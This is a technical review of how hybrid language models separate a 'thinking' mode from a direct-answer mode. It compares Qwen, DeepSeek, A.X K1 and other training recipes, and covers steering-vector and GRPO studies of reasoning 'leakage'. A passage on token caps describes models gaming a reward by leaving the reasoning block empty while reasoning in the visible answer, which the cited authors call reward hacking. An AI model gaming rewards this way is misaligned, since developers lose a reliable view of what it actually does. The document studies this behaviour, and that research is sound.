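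On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of a broad multiple-choice test, the recipe cut the average answer from 2,014 tokens to 957 and the number of reflective words from 24,653 to 4,017. Accuracy fell from 80.97% to 60.61%, below the original model's 66.25%. Wang and colleagues say the recipe maintains accuracy, which is true on MATH500 but not on MMLU-STEM. Much of the earlier model's accuracy on this test probably came from the deliberation that the recipe removed.

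The most favourable result for training alone comes from Phi-4, a dense model with 14 billion parameters. After the same recipe, its direct answers on MATH500 averaged 531 tokens and contained three reflective words in total, so by this measure one shared set of weights separated the modes almost completely. In thinking mode it scored 92.5%, slightly above a specialist trained only on thinking. However, its direct-answer accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 80.0% for the original model, and it produced 2,906 reflective words on the full MMLU test. Wang and colleagues later used the recipe as a baseline for Path-Lock Expert, which has a separate feed-forward network for each mode, and called the recipe's control only partial.

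### Leakage also buys accuracy

The earlier comparison with specialists shows how much unwanted reasoning can improve accuracy. On MATH500, the hybrid scored 77.4% in direct mode with an average of 2,971 tokens, while the direct-answer specialist scored 53.1% with 430. Reasoning had leaked into the hybrid's direct answers, which contained 64,622 reflective words, while the specialist's contained none. A user who wanted correct answers might still prefer the hybrid, even though its answers were about seven times as long.

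The specialist is a reference for what this training set teaches, but a poor guide to how accurate a brief answer can be. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 75% with 609 tokens and no reflective words. Whether the specialist got worse or never became that good depends on which model it started from, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The text lists the base model, which has had no instruction training, but the table's caption lists the Instruct version.

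The starting checkpoint could also affect leakage. The mixed model in the previous table was trained on 80,000 examples in about the same proportions as this hybrid, but its direct answers averaged only 1,086 tokens. If one run began from the base model and the other from the Instruct version, that may explain much of the difference.

The AIME24 results in the specialist comparison are unreliable. The comparison table lists the hybrid at 5% and 854 tokens in direct mode, which are exactly the figures reported elsewhere for the two-phase model with 140,000 examples. An appendix lists 23.3% and 5,744 tokens for a model whose other results match the hybrid's. The appendix figures would mean heavy leakage on AIME24, while the table's would mean very little.

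### Checking the word count

To find out whether words such as "wait" indicate real reasoning, Wang and colleagues used their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify each response as having no reasoning, reasoning inside the thinking block, or an empty block with reasoning in the visible answer. The model classified 94–100% of thinking responses as having reasoning inside the block, and nearly all direct responses as having it in the visible answer.

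The word count is still a poor measure of how much reasoning an answer contains, as the earlier MATH500 example showed. The test also covered only Qwen3 models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have been a useful control. If the judge also found reasoning in its worked solutions, the verdict would reflect ordinary step-by-step explanation rather than leakage from another mode.

The judge did not assess the models trained with the new recipe, so the word count is the only evidence for the fall from 5,917 reflective words to 522. The count is also unstable, since a second evaluation of the recipe found 1,535 reflective words at almost the same average length (593 tokens). This is still well below 5,917, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

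### A data limit or a floor?

Leakage on MATH500 was still falling at the largest amount of data, whereas a plateau might have indicated a limit on what shared weights can do. Between 80,000 and 140,000 examples, direct answers shortened from 1,086 tokens to 776 under mixed training and from 640 to 586 under two-phase training. On AIME24, the two-phase figure fell from 1,398 to 854. The three mixed runs with 53,000 to 64,000 direct answers all averaged between 761 and 789 tokens on MATH500, which could be the beginning of a plateau. But two-phase training produced much shorter answers with the same weights, so any plateau comes from the mixed order of training, not the architecture.

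Adding mathematical data shortened direct answers much less outside mathematics. On GPQA, the average length of Qwen's direct answers fell only from 5,503 tokens to 4,583 as the training set grew sevenfold, while the original model averaged 977. Llama's average fell to 987 tokens at 80,000 examples, then rose to 3,353 at 140,000. Two-phase training with the same number of examples reduced it to 745.

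A plausible reason that leakage did not fall on GPQA as it did on MATH500 is that the models learned to answer directly on mathematics problems without learning that the marker applies to every subject. Adding direct answers to science questions to the training data would test this. If leakage on GPQA then fell similarly, the cause would be the range of subjects in the data. Unless the smaller datasets were repeated more often, the experiments on data scale also varied training length, so they can't fully separate the effect of too few examples from that of too little training.

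### When mixing switches thinking off

The developers of SK Telecom's A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, had to overcome the opposite failure. In *Building Reasoning Mode Selection for A.X K1*, the South Korean games company KRAFTON describes the tests it ran for the project. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 46,000 thinking examples and 37,000 direct ones, all about following instructions. After training on a simple mix of the two, the model answered directly even in thinking mode. Long reasoning evidently doesn't always dominate a mixture, although the Interference Hypothesis might suggest that it does.

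The collapse happened even though the researchers had already removed one source of confusion from the prompt. If direct mode begins with an empty reasoning block, both modes start with the same opening tag, and a model in thinking mode may close the block at once. To avoid this, they began thinking responses with the opening tag and direct responses with only the closing tag.

Changing the ratio of the two kinds of data helped only within a narrow and unstable range. Training on thinking examples first and direct answers second was worse, because every thinking response broke the required format. KRAFTON compares this order to Qwen3's, but KRAFTON's second stage contained only direct answers. Qwen3 and Wang and colleagues both kept thinking examples in their second stage, which is probably why their models could still reason afterwards.

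The remedy that worked was to give every question an answer in both modes. The researchers made the direct version by deleting the reasoning from the thinking version. Both modes then performed well with few format errors. According to KRAFTON, when some questions appear only with thinking and others only without, a model can infer the mode from the question's subject or tone and ignore the marker.

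A small extension of the earlier mode-bit example shows how this happens. Let m be 1 when the marker selects thinking, and let q be 1 when the question is of the kind that comes with thinking in the training set. The model computes

output = β + γm + δq,

with a target of 0 for direct answers and 1 for thinking. If m and q always agree in training, then β = 0 with any γ and δ that add up to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at γ = δ = ½. A user who then selects thinking for the other kind of question has m = 1 and q = 0, and gets 0.5 instead of 1. Pairing breaks the link between m and q, and the only perfect fit left is γ = 1 and δ = 0. More weights would not have solved this problem, because the training data didn't say which of the two signals to follow.

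This may also explain why pairing helped here, while Wang and colleagues got shorter direct answers without it. Their unpaired questions all came from one collection of mathematics problems, so a question probably gave little hint of its mode. The two teams' measures also differed, since KRAFTON counted format errors, not deliberation in the visible answer.

Pairing makes the training set larger, so the researchers also tried averaging the weights of a thinking specialist and a direct-answer specialist, this time with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. When the thinking specialist made up 80% of the average, the merged model made no format errors in either mode on the instruction-following test. Compared with the specialists, it scored 3.9 points higher in thinking mode and 1.7 points lower in direct mode. Giving the direct-answer specialist a larger share made the model skip its reasoning more often.

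A.X K1 itself combined both methods, with the same 80:20 proportion for the averaging. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report*, its developers then used reinforcement learning in both modes. The reward was 1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, with a further −1 for misused reasoning tags, but no direct penalty for deliberation outside the reasoning block. The report compares A.X K1 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6 in direct mode on accuracy but not length, so A.X K1 is better evidence about selecting a mode than about leakage.

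### More direct answers with thinking data held fixed

Cao, Zhang and Bloem avoided the main weakness of the earlier ratio experiments in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from a student workshop at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They kept 1,500 thinking examples in every run and varied the number of direct answers from 375 to 6,000. They also compared training on the thinking examples first, on the direct answers first, and on the two alternately. They ran each combination three times.

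Accuracy in thinking mode averaged 22.4% with the fewest direct answers and 19.9% with the most. The number of thinking examples was the same, so a shortage of them can't explain the drop. This is a better sign of interference than the corresponding result from Wang and colleagues, but the drop is small, about nine questions out of 375. Direct-answer accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.1%.

Cao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.58 between accuracy in the two modes and take it as a sign of inherent tension. The 21 averages in their results table give only about −0.16, so the relationship seems to depend heavily on how they grouped the results. They also recommend alternating the examples because this order had the best average accuracy, but the averages for the three orders differ by less than one percentage point in either mode, too little to favour any of them. None of the three matches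 Qwen3's order, which ends with a mixture.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how a model first learns to separate the modes. Cao and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which already had both modes, and trained only a small low-rank adapter for one pass through the data. Such an adapter has much less room for two behaviours than the full model, so any interference could reflect the adapter's size. The direct examples were grade-school problems and the thinking examples were olympiad problems, in both training and testing. A model that ignored the marker and based its mode on the question alone could therefore have obtained the same scores. Cao and colleagues measured response length but did not count signs of deliberation.

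### Later recipes

SK Telecom kept the paired approach for its next model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, fine-tuned on paired thinking and direct answers and then trained with several stages of reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that the method remains practical at a larger scale, but it doesn't show how much the model leaks.

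Other recent methods aim to reduce leakage by using reinforcement learning in direct mode. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes one that caps every direct answer at the same number of tokens and another, by Gan and colleagues (2026), that sets a separate cap for each question. Such a cap leaves all the weights shared and can discourage long deliberation, but a short answer can still contain some deliberation.

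## Separate checkpoints: two models that share no weights

With two separate models, training one can't change the other. Alibaba's Qwen team began releasing its models in pairs in July 2025, three months after launching Qwen3 as a family of hybrid models. The Instruct version answers without a reasoning block, and the Thinking version always writes one. Both names end in 2507, for July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of the April design.

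### Why Qwen stopped merging the modes

In a post on X that VentureBeat quoted, the Qwen team said it would train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible". In its documentation, the team also attributes the decision to community input and further research, which it doesn't describe there.

Lin, who worked on the team, writes in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that "the hard part is data". Customers who use a direct-answer model to rewrite text, label it or extract fields from it want short, cheap answers in a strict format. A thinking model should use more tokens on hard problems and explore alternatives. Lin argues that unless developers curate the combined data carefully, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the team did not get everything right when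 it tried to merge the modes and improve its data at the same time.

This supports the data explanation at least as much as the interference explanation. Lin says the two behaviours conflict, but the safeguard he mentions is better data curation, which leaves every weight shared. He also says the models were split because many customers wanted cheap direct answers in large volumes and had little use for a hybrid, and because separate models let teams concentrate on the data and training problems of one mode at a time.

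Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, judged that the serving advantages of a hybrid don't justify the technical difficulty of training one. That could be true even if a carefully trained hybrid could match two separate models.

### The scores Qwen reported

The table compares each mode of the original hybrids with the separate model that replaced it. AIME25 and HMMT25 are mathematics competitions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

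| Test | Hybrid, direct | Instruct-2507 | Hybrid, thinking | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **235 billion parameters** | | | | |
| AIME25 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| HMMT25 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 83.9 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9 | 51.8 | 55.7 | 74.1 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| **4 billion parameters** | | | | |
| AIME25 | 19.1 | 47.4 | 65.6 | 81.3 |
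| GPQA | 41.7 | 62.0 | 55.9 | 65.8 |

At the larger size, only one score on Qwen's two model cards fell. The Instruct model dropped from 59.6 to 57.3 on Aider-Polyglot, a coding test.

The gains are large, but separation wasn't the only change. Qwen spent the three months before the release scaling up the model's reasoning, and it says the new Thinking version thinks for longer. It says the same of the four-billion-parameter Thinking model. The Instruct model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 12.2 to 54.3. Removing the thinking mode is unlikely to explain that rise. Qwen lists better coverage of rare knowledge among the improvements, so the training material probably changed as well.

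The Instruct models beat the hybrids' thinking mode on GPQA at both sizes. That would be surprising if separation had only freed direct answering from interference, because the thinking mode reasons at length. A fair test would need a hybrid trained on the 2507 data with the same computing power. Without one, we can tell from the scores that Qwen's later models were better, but not how much of the improvement came from separating them.

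### A non-thinking model that deliberates

Qwen uses "non-thinking" to describe the format of the output: the model doesn't generate a reasoning block. For the larger Instruct model, Qwen still recommends allowing 16,384 tokens of output for most queries and asking for step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues tested the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on four benchmarks, first with the plain question and then with /no_think added.

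| Benchmark | Prompt | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Reflective tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Plain | 63.33% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| AIME24 | With /no_think | 56.67% | 7,950 | 1.81 |
| MATH500 | Plain | 94.52% | 1,813 | 0.36 |
| MATH500 | With /no_think | 94.36% | 1,675 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | Plain | 42.32% | 445 | 0.14 |
| GPQA | With /no_think | 42.02% | 433 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-STEM | Plain | 87.54% | 296 | 0.05 |
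| MMLU-STEM | With /no_think | 87.58% | 283 | 0.04 |

The separate "non-thinking" model wrote nearly 10,000 tokens to solve an AIME24 problem, whose answer is a whole number below 1,000. Adding /no_think shortened its output by a fifth and lowered its accuracy by the equivalent of two of the 30 problems. The hybrid Qwen3-4B in thinking mode scored 68% on the same problems, with an average of 16,466 tokens. The separate model was almost as accurate and wrote more than half as much.

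It also wrote more reflective tokens than the hybrid did in direct mode. The paper gives two sets of figures for the hybrid, and this is true on all four benchmarks with one set and on all but AIME24 with the other. So by this measure, giving direct answers their own weights didn't reduce hesitation. Some of Qwen's reported gain on AIME25 may also come from reflective text, since a model that works through a problem in its visible answer can score well without a reasoning block. Qwen's card for the larger model doesn't list answer lengths, which could confirm this.

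The habit depends on the question. On GPQA and MMLU-STEM, the Instruct model gave short answers, shorter even than the hybrid's direct answers. Its GPQA accuracy was far below the 62.0 that Qwen reports for the same model. The two teams may have used prompts that drew out different amounts of reasoning, in which case the 445-token length is partly due to the prompt.

Adding /no_think is a weak test of whether a prompt could stop the deliberation. Qwen releases this model without a mode switch, so the marker may have no special meaning for it. The small but consistent drop in length could be left over from hybrid training, or the model may be responding to the ordinary meaning of the words. An instruction to give only the final number would be a stronger test.

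Interference from training both modes together is an unlikely cause, because this model has only one mode. The other possible causes are harder to tell apart, because each would produce a separate model that writes out long reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the model's descent from a hybrid. Qwen describes its Instruct models as updates of the hybrids' non-thinking mode, but that doesn't establish which weights training started from. Qwen could also have fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions, or rewarded correct mathematics answers without penalising length.

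Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also has no thinking mode, but on AIME24 it averaged 1,729 tokens and no reflective tokens, with an accuracy of 6.67%. Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge this model's answers, and it labelled them "no reasoning" on MATH500, AIME24 and GPQA. This makes the judge more credible, because it evidently didn't count every worked solution as leaked reasoning. The two models differ in size and pretraining as well as in later training, so comparing them isn't enough on its own to identify the cause. But Wang and colleagues also trained a specialist from Qwen3-4B-Base on filtered direct answers, and it averaged only 941 tokens on AIME24, so a model of this size and family can learn to answer briefly.

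Separate weights are therefore not enough for a direct-answer mode if the model's own training favours deliberation.

### DeepSeek merged what Qwen had split

A month later, on 21 August 2025, DeepSeek did the opposite and replaced two models with one. It had offered V3 for direct answers and R1 for reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) described the new model, V3.1, as "one model, two modes". The chat template, the fixed text that software places around a user's message, selects the mode. Customers could still choose between deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, but both names now referred to modes of the same model, so the options a product lists don't show whether its modes share weights.

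DeepSeek claims that V3.1's thinking mode gives answers of comparable quality to those of R1-0528, the latest version of its separate reasoning model, but faster. *DeepSeek 3.1* (Willison, 2025) cites Drew Breunig's observation that in DeepSeek's own tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, thinking mode matched R1-0528's scores with 25–50% fewer tokens.

V3.1 kept up with R1, which suggests that merging the modes did not badly damage reasoning. Further training may have hidden some damage, because DeepSeek extended the original V3 base model to handle longer texts and then gave it new post-training. The comparison also covers only the thinking mode, so it doesn't show how much V3.1 reasons when a user turns thinking off.

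Qwen's models improved after a split, and DeepSeek's got more efficient after a merger. Both companies also changed their training in those releases, so neither release isolates the effect of sharing weights. Other developers had also chosen hybrids. Lin points to GLM-4.5, which has both modes, and to Anthropic, which introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with optional extended thinking and argued that reasoning should be integrated into a model. Lin still considers a merged model the right goal in principle, if it offers a smooth range of effort instead of "two awkwardly stitched personalities".

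### Separate training, then one model

The developers of some 2026 models, including DeepSeek-V4, used separate weights only for specialists, which they then distilled into one model. Raschka describes a similar method for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has low, high and maximum effort settings. Moonshot began with a maximum-effort specialist, then lowered its token budget to train the high- and low-effort versions. It did this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and distilled the nine resulting specialists into a single model. An instruction in the prompt selects the effort level.

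On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response over the budget received −1, even if it was correct. The specialists shared an origin, but each could learn a different budget without affecting the others. The most useful evidence on interference would be a comparison of K3 with each specialist on both length and accuracy. However, all three settings allow reasoning, so even a perfect match would provide little evidence about a mode that is meant to have none.

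GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lets users turn reasoning off completely for each request. In the version that users can run themselves, direct responses begin with only the closing tag of the reasoning block, the same method KRAFTON used. Z.ai added the switch through fine-tuning and then ran three stages of reinforcement learning. Finally, it distilled checkpoints from the earlier stages back into the model to recover abilities that may have weakened along the way. Z.ai thus used more training to try to repair any damage from sequential training, rather than permanently dividing the weights.

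Raschka also describes two other recent models that keep every setting in one checkpoint. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has regular, medium-effort and reasoning-off modes. The developers taught it medium effort with examples from another model and used that setting in about 2.5% of the prompts for one stage of reinforcement learning. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort value between 0 and 1, and its training penalized each token more heavily when the requested effort was low.

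These examples show that hybrids were a common choice in 2026, but not how common, because Raschka selected models whose developers had explained how they trained an effort setting. That leaves out any company that sells two models instead. He also notes that the technical reports omit many details needed for a controlled comparison.

### The cost of two models, and who chooses

The memory and computation needed to serve the models also affect the choice, so developers with different customers can reach different decisions. Qwen publishes versions of its 235-billion-parameter Instruct and Thinking models that store most weights in one byte each, so each model takes up about 235 gigabytes and the pair about 470. A company that offers both modes to everyone must keep both models loaded, and when a conversation switches modes, the second model has to process the earlier messages again. A customer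 who only labels documents needs just one of the two models, so the separation requires no extra memory or computation.

Using separate models also requires choosing which one handles each request. Qwen leaves this choice to the user. A developer can instead use a router, a small program or model that reads the request and chooses. Raschka thinks the Auto mode that OpenAI offered with GPT-5, which chose the reasoning effort automatically, was "probably more miss than hit", and by mid-2026 he could no longer find it in the interface. OpenAI hasn't published how the effort settings of the later GPT-5.6 work, but Raschka guesses that they only change the instructions given to one model.

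A router can make mistakes that a manual switch avoids, such as sending a hard problem to the direct-answer model. Even when the router picks the right model, it doesn't control what that model writes. If a user asked for a direct answer to an AIME24 problem and the router chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the reply would still be thousands of tokens long.

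## Reinforcement learning and steering: where leakage comes from in shared weights

A hybrid model can start to deliberate in direct mode even when developers train it only in that mode. *Thinking Leakage*, by Zehao Liu and Vasant Honavar of Pennsylvania State University, measures how much of the accuracy gained from this training depends on reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode.

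Liu and Honavar trained three hybrid models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B) only in direct mode, using three methods. The first was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The second was supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning traces from another dataset. The third was self-distillation, which combined the model's own answers with outside solutions and used a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The test set had 120 problems, 30 from each of four mathematics competitions, and each model answered every problem 16 times.

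GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in direct mode from 17.8% to 47.2%, and the average answer grew from 4,268 tokens to 9,293. In thinking mode, the original model scored 55.7% with 17,782 tokens, so the training brought direct mode closer to thinking mode in both accuracy and length.

### The leakage direction

Take the vector h that a layer of the original model passes on at each token, average it over all the tokens the model generates in thinking mode, and call the result h̄_T. The same average for direct mode is h̄_N. The leakage direction is the difference

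v = h̄_T − h̄_N.

Training changes the direct-mode average to some new vector h̄_N′. The drift along the leakage direction is

d = (h̄_N′ − h̄_N) · v / |v|².

A drift of 0 means the direct mode has not moved along this direction, and a drift of 1 means it has reached the original thinking mode's position along it. For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, with h̄_N = (0, 0) and h̄_T = (4, 0). If training moves the direct mode to (3, 1), the drift is 12/16 = 0.75. The change in the second entry doesn't count because the two modes originally did not differ in that entry.

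Liu and Honavar took most of their measurements at layer 20. In Qwen3-8B, GRPO moved the direct-mode average by 53% of the original gap between the modes after 200 steps and by 66% after 500, almost entirely along the leakage direction. The thinking-mode average moved by only 6% and 10%, although both modes used the same weights. These are averages at one layer, so they don't rule out damage to thinking mode elsewhere.

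Drift also correlated with accuracy across checkpoints. The most accurate checkpoints had moved furthest towards thinking mode, while the few that became less accurate than the original model had moved in the opposite direction. But a model could learn better ways to solve problems and just happen to sound more like its thinking mode, so Liu and Honavar intervened on the drift directly.

### Adding the direction to an untouched model

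The first intervention, steering, leaves the weights alone. While the original model answers in direct mode, the software adds a multiple of the leakage direction at every generated token:

h ← h + αv.

At α = 1, this adds the full average difference between the modes. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, direct mode | 17.8% | 4,268 |
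| Steered, α = 0.5 | 23.1% | 4,940 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 33.5% | 6,850 |
| Steered, α = 1.5 | 43.5% | 10,773 |
| Steered, α = 2 | 45.1% | 14,587 |
| After 500 steps of GRPO, direct mode | 47.2% | 9,293 |
| Original, thinking mode | 55.7% | 17,782 |

At its best strength, steering recovered 92–110% of the best trained checkpoint's gain, depending on the model. This needed an α of 1.5 or 2, which is much further than training had moved any of the models. Liu and Honavar estimated that steering each original model only as far as its best checkpoint had drifted would produce 28–44% of the gain from training. The 92–110% figures therefore measure how much accuracy the direction can bring out, not how much of the trained model's gain came from a shift in that direction.

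The GRPO model also wrote about a third less than the best steered model and was slightly more accurate. Training had capped every answer at 8,192 tokens, which probably taught the model to reach an answer sooner. Some of what it learned was therefore useful, even if the underlying reasoning predated training.

### Subtracting the drift from a trained model

The opposite intervention, counter-steering, starts with a trained model and subtracts the drift it has acquired:

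h ← h − dv.

This returns the average position along the leakage direction to its original level. The leakage ratio is the share of the accuracy gain that disappears:

λ = (A_trained − A_counter) / (A_trained − A_original),

where A stands for accuracy in direct mode. For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, accuracy was 47.2% before counter-steering and 34.9% after it, and the original model scored 17.8%. The ratio is

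λ = (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 12.3 / 29.4 = 0.42.

So 42% of the gain depended on the drift, and the remaining gain was 17.1 points. The next table compares this checkpoint with the best checkpoints from the other two methods.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | After counter-steering | Points lost | Gain remaining | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 500 steps | 47.2% | 34.9% | 12.3 | 17.1 | 42% |
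| Supervised fine-tuning, 50 steps | 41.7% | 26.7% | 15.0 | 8.9 | 63% |
| Self-distillation, 25 steps | 33.1% | 21.0% | 12.1 | 3.2 | 79% |

The self-distilled model has the highest ratio, but it lost no more accuracy than the GRPO model. Its ratio is high because its total gain was about half the GRPO model's. A developer who compared only the ratios could wrongly conclude that self-distillation caused the most leakage.

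Across nine checkpoints from the three models, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%, and counter-steering removed 54.5% of the gain on average. Liu and Honavar chose these nine from fifteen because they had improved and drifted towards thinking mode. That selection matters less than it might seem, because every large improvement came with drift, and none of the other six checkpoints had gained more than about three percentage points.

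### Did the intervention just damage the text?

Adding or subtracting a vector at every token can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, and its accuracy may fall simply because the text gets worse. Counter-steering raised the share of answers stuck in repetition from 2.2% to 4.5% for the GRPO model in the table, and from 4.8% to 28.2% for the self-distilled one. The highest leakage ratio therefore comes from a checkpoint whose text became much more repetitive.

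Repetition doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy. When Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally, 91% of the drop remained. This check detects only the most visible damage, because an answer can end normally and still contain reasoning that the intervention disrupted.

Two checkpoints of MiniCPM4.1-8B provide a better test. Training had moved them away from thinking mode, so undoing their drift meant adding the leakage direction. Adding it made each checkpoint 1.7 percentage points more accurate. The improvement is small, but general damage would have lowered their accuracy.

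Liu and Honavar also tried other directions, including a reference direction that runs from the direct mode to the clean solution the model writes after it has finished thinking. Steering the original Qwen3-8B this way made its answers look like the result of thinking without adding the thinking itself. It halved the length of the answers and lowered accuracy slightly, to 15.9%, whereas the leakage direction at the same α raised accuracy to 33.5%.

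The controls for counter-steering are less convincing. Subtracting the drift along the reference direction or a random one barely affected the trained Qwen models, but there was almost no drift in those directions to subtract. Only MiniCPM4.1-8B had drifted substantially along the reference direction, about half as far as along the leakage direction. Its accuracy was 43.6% before counter-steering, 45.1% after removing the drift along the reference direction, and 30.4% after removing the drift along the leakage direction instead.

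Subtracting the leakage direction also hurt the original models, which had no acquired drift. For the same amount of subtraction, they lost a third to a half as much accuracy as the trained models. Their direct answers probably contained some useful deliberation, so part of the trained models' loss may come from removing reasoning that was there before training.

### Old reasoning or new skills

The gain that survives counter-steering may still come from leakage along other directions or at other layers, rather than from new skill. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group, looked at more of the network in the similarly titled *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in direct mode. For Qwen3-8B, they identified the eight directions at each layer that best separated the modes. While the trained model answered, they replaced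 its values along those directions with the original model's values for the same text, at every layer but the last.

This cut accuracy on 90 competition problems from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain. Putting the trained model's values into the original transferred 50% of the gain. Replacing values along eight random directions had little effect. Replacing them along the eight directions in which the activations varied most removed 22% of the gain, as did replacing them along only the average difference between the modes, so a single direction can miss a large part of the leakage. These percentages are approximate because each model answered each problem only twice.

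Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives a more direct sign that the training had brought back the thinking mode. They multiplied the change that training had made to the weights, without any further training. At three times its size, 51% of direct answers contained the tag that closes a reasoning block, although the prompt had already closed the block. The tag appeared once in each of those answers, typically 91% of the way through, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode. The original model never wrote this tag in 1,260 direct answers, and the reward didn't depend on it, so better mathematics alone would not explain its appearance.

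Accuracy rose to 72% at that size, just under the original thinking mode's 74%. When Liu and Honavar steered their best GRPO model further towards thinking, its accuracy also stopped just short of the original thinking mode's, at 55.3% compared with 55.7%. Both results suggest that the training mostly made existing ability available in direct mode. But both groups trained on mathematics for at most a few hundred steps, starting from models that already reasoned well, so the results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach new skills.

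Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked the same question about an earlier stage, when a model without a thinking mode becomes a reasoning model. They tried to rebuild the reasoning model's performance by combining directions that bring out kinds of reasoning already present in the base model with the reasoning model's choices about when to use each kind. Success would mean that the reasoning model had mainly learned when to use skills the base model already had. The share of performance they recovered differed greatly between models trained by reinforcement learning and models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. They concluded that the two methods teach fundamentally different things, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

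### How rewarding correct answers produces leakage

GRPO can increase deliberation even if the reward checks only the final answer. Suppose the model writes five answers to a question, and each earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. The weight that each answer gets in the update, its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If one answer is correct, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.89. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45. Nothing here refers to length or style. But if the correct answer is more likely to be the one that stopped to check its work, the update also makes checking more probable.

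Zhu and colleagues tested this on 20 answers by the original Qwen3-8B to each of 256 training questions. They measured how closely each answer resembled thinking by comparing the probabilities the model gave it after a thinking prompt and after a direct prompt. Among answers to the same question, correct ones ranked three percentile points higher on this scale than wrong ones, a small difference that training repeatedly reinforces.

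They then took a single gradient step from the original model. With the real advantages, the direct mode moved 0.0075 of the way towards thinking mode. With the advantages shuffled among the answers to each question, it moved 0.0022 of that distance in the opposite direction. It hardly moved when every answer had the same weight. The answers were the same each time, so the movement came from which answers got higher rewards. After 67 steps of actual training, the model had moved 0.56 of the way.

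The direct mode began to deliberate because deliberation earned more reward in that mode. Interference between two training signals was not the cause, since the training contained no thinking examples and therefore no thinking gradient to oppose the direct-answer one. In the earlier formula for a mixed gradient step, π₁ is zero and the conflict term disappears.

Sharing weights may still have made the leakage easier. The model had already learned to reason at length in thinking mode, and a fairly small change was enough to make that behaviour more common in direct mode. A model that had never reasoned at length might have to be trained for much longer before it showed the same behaviour.

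The reward explains only the GRPO results. In Liu and Honavar's supervised runs, the training examples were reasoning traces, so the models learned deliberation from the data. Supervised fine-tuning had produced its full drift by the earliest checkpoint they measured, while the drift under GRPO grew throughout training. Both studies started from Qwen3-8B as Alibaba released it, so neither explains why that model already leaked.

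We don't yet know whether a separate direct-answer expert, such as the one in Path-Lock Expert, would learn to deliberate under the same reward. The two GRPO studies used only models with fully shared weights, and the published results for Path-Lock Expert come from supervised fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could train a separated model and a dense one from the same checkpoint, with the same questions and reward, then compare the length and hesitation of their direct answers. If the separated model leaked less, sharing weights would be part of the cause, but if both leaked equally, separating the weights would not protect against this reward.

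### Token caps and other changes to the reward

The incentive to deliberate is even stronger when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose its own mode. To save computing power, they may reward a correct direct answer more than a correct thinking answer. The model can then get the highest reward by leaving the reasoning block empty and reasoning in the visible answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026), by Gan and colleagues, treats this as reward hacking, or getting a reward without doing what the developers intended.

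A single cap on the length of direct answers doesn't suit every question. Suppose a clean solution takes 100 tokens for an easy problem and 900 for a hard one. A limit of 200 would reject proper solutions to the hard problem, while a limit of 1,000 would allow 900 tokens of deliberation on the easy one. Gan and colleagues therefore base each question's limit on the solution that the model writes after its reasoning block in thinking mode, because the length of that solution is an estimate of how long an answer needs to be without deliberation.

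A generous length limit is not enough to prevent leakage. Liu and Honavar capped every training answer at 8,192 tokens in their GRPO runs, and the direct mode still moved most of the way towards thinking. Zhu and colleagues also included a small penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities, which did not prevent leakage either. A larger penalty might, but it would also limit any real improvement in direct answering.

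Developers could instead penalise words such as "wait", although a model might then learn to deliberate without using them. Fine-tuning on clean direct answers before reinforcement learning gives the model a better starting point, but it can start deliberating again if the reward still favours deliberation.

### Where in the network the mode is decided

Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own weighting of the earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers. Zhu and colleagues ended the direct-answer prompt with an empty reasoning block of four tokens. Attention has to carry the signal from this block to the answer, and they tested how many heads this takes.

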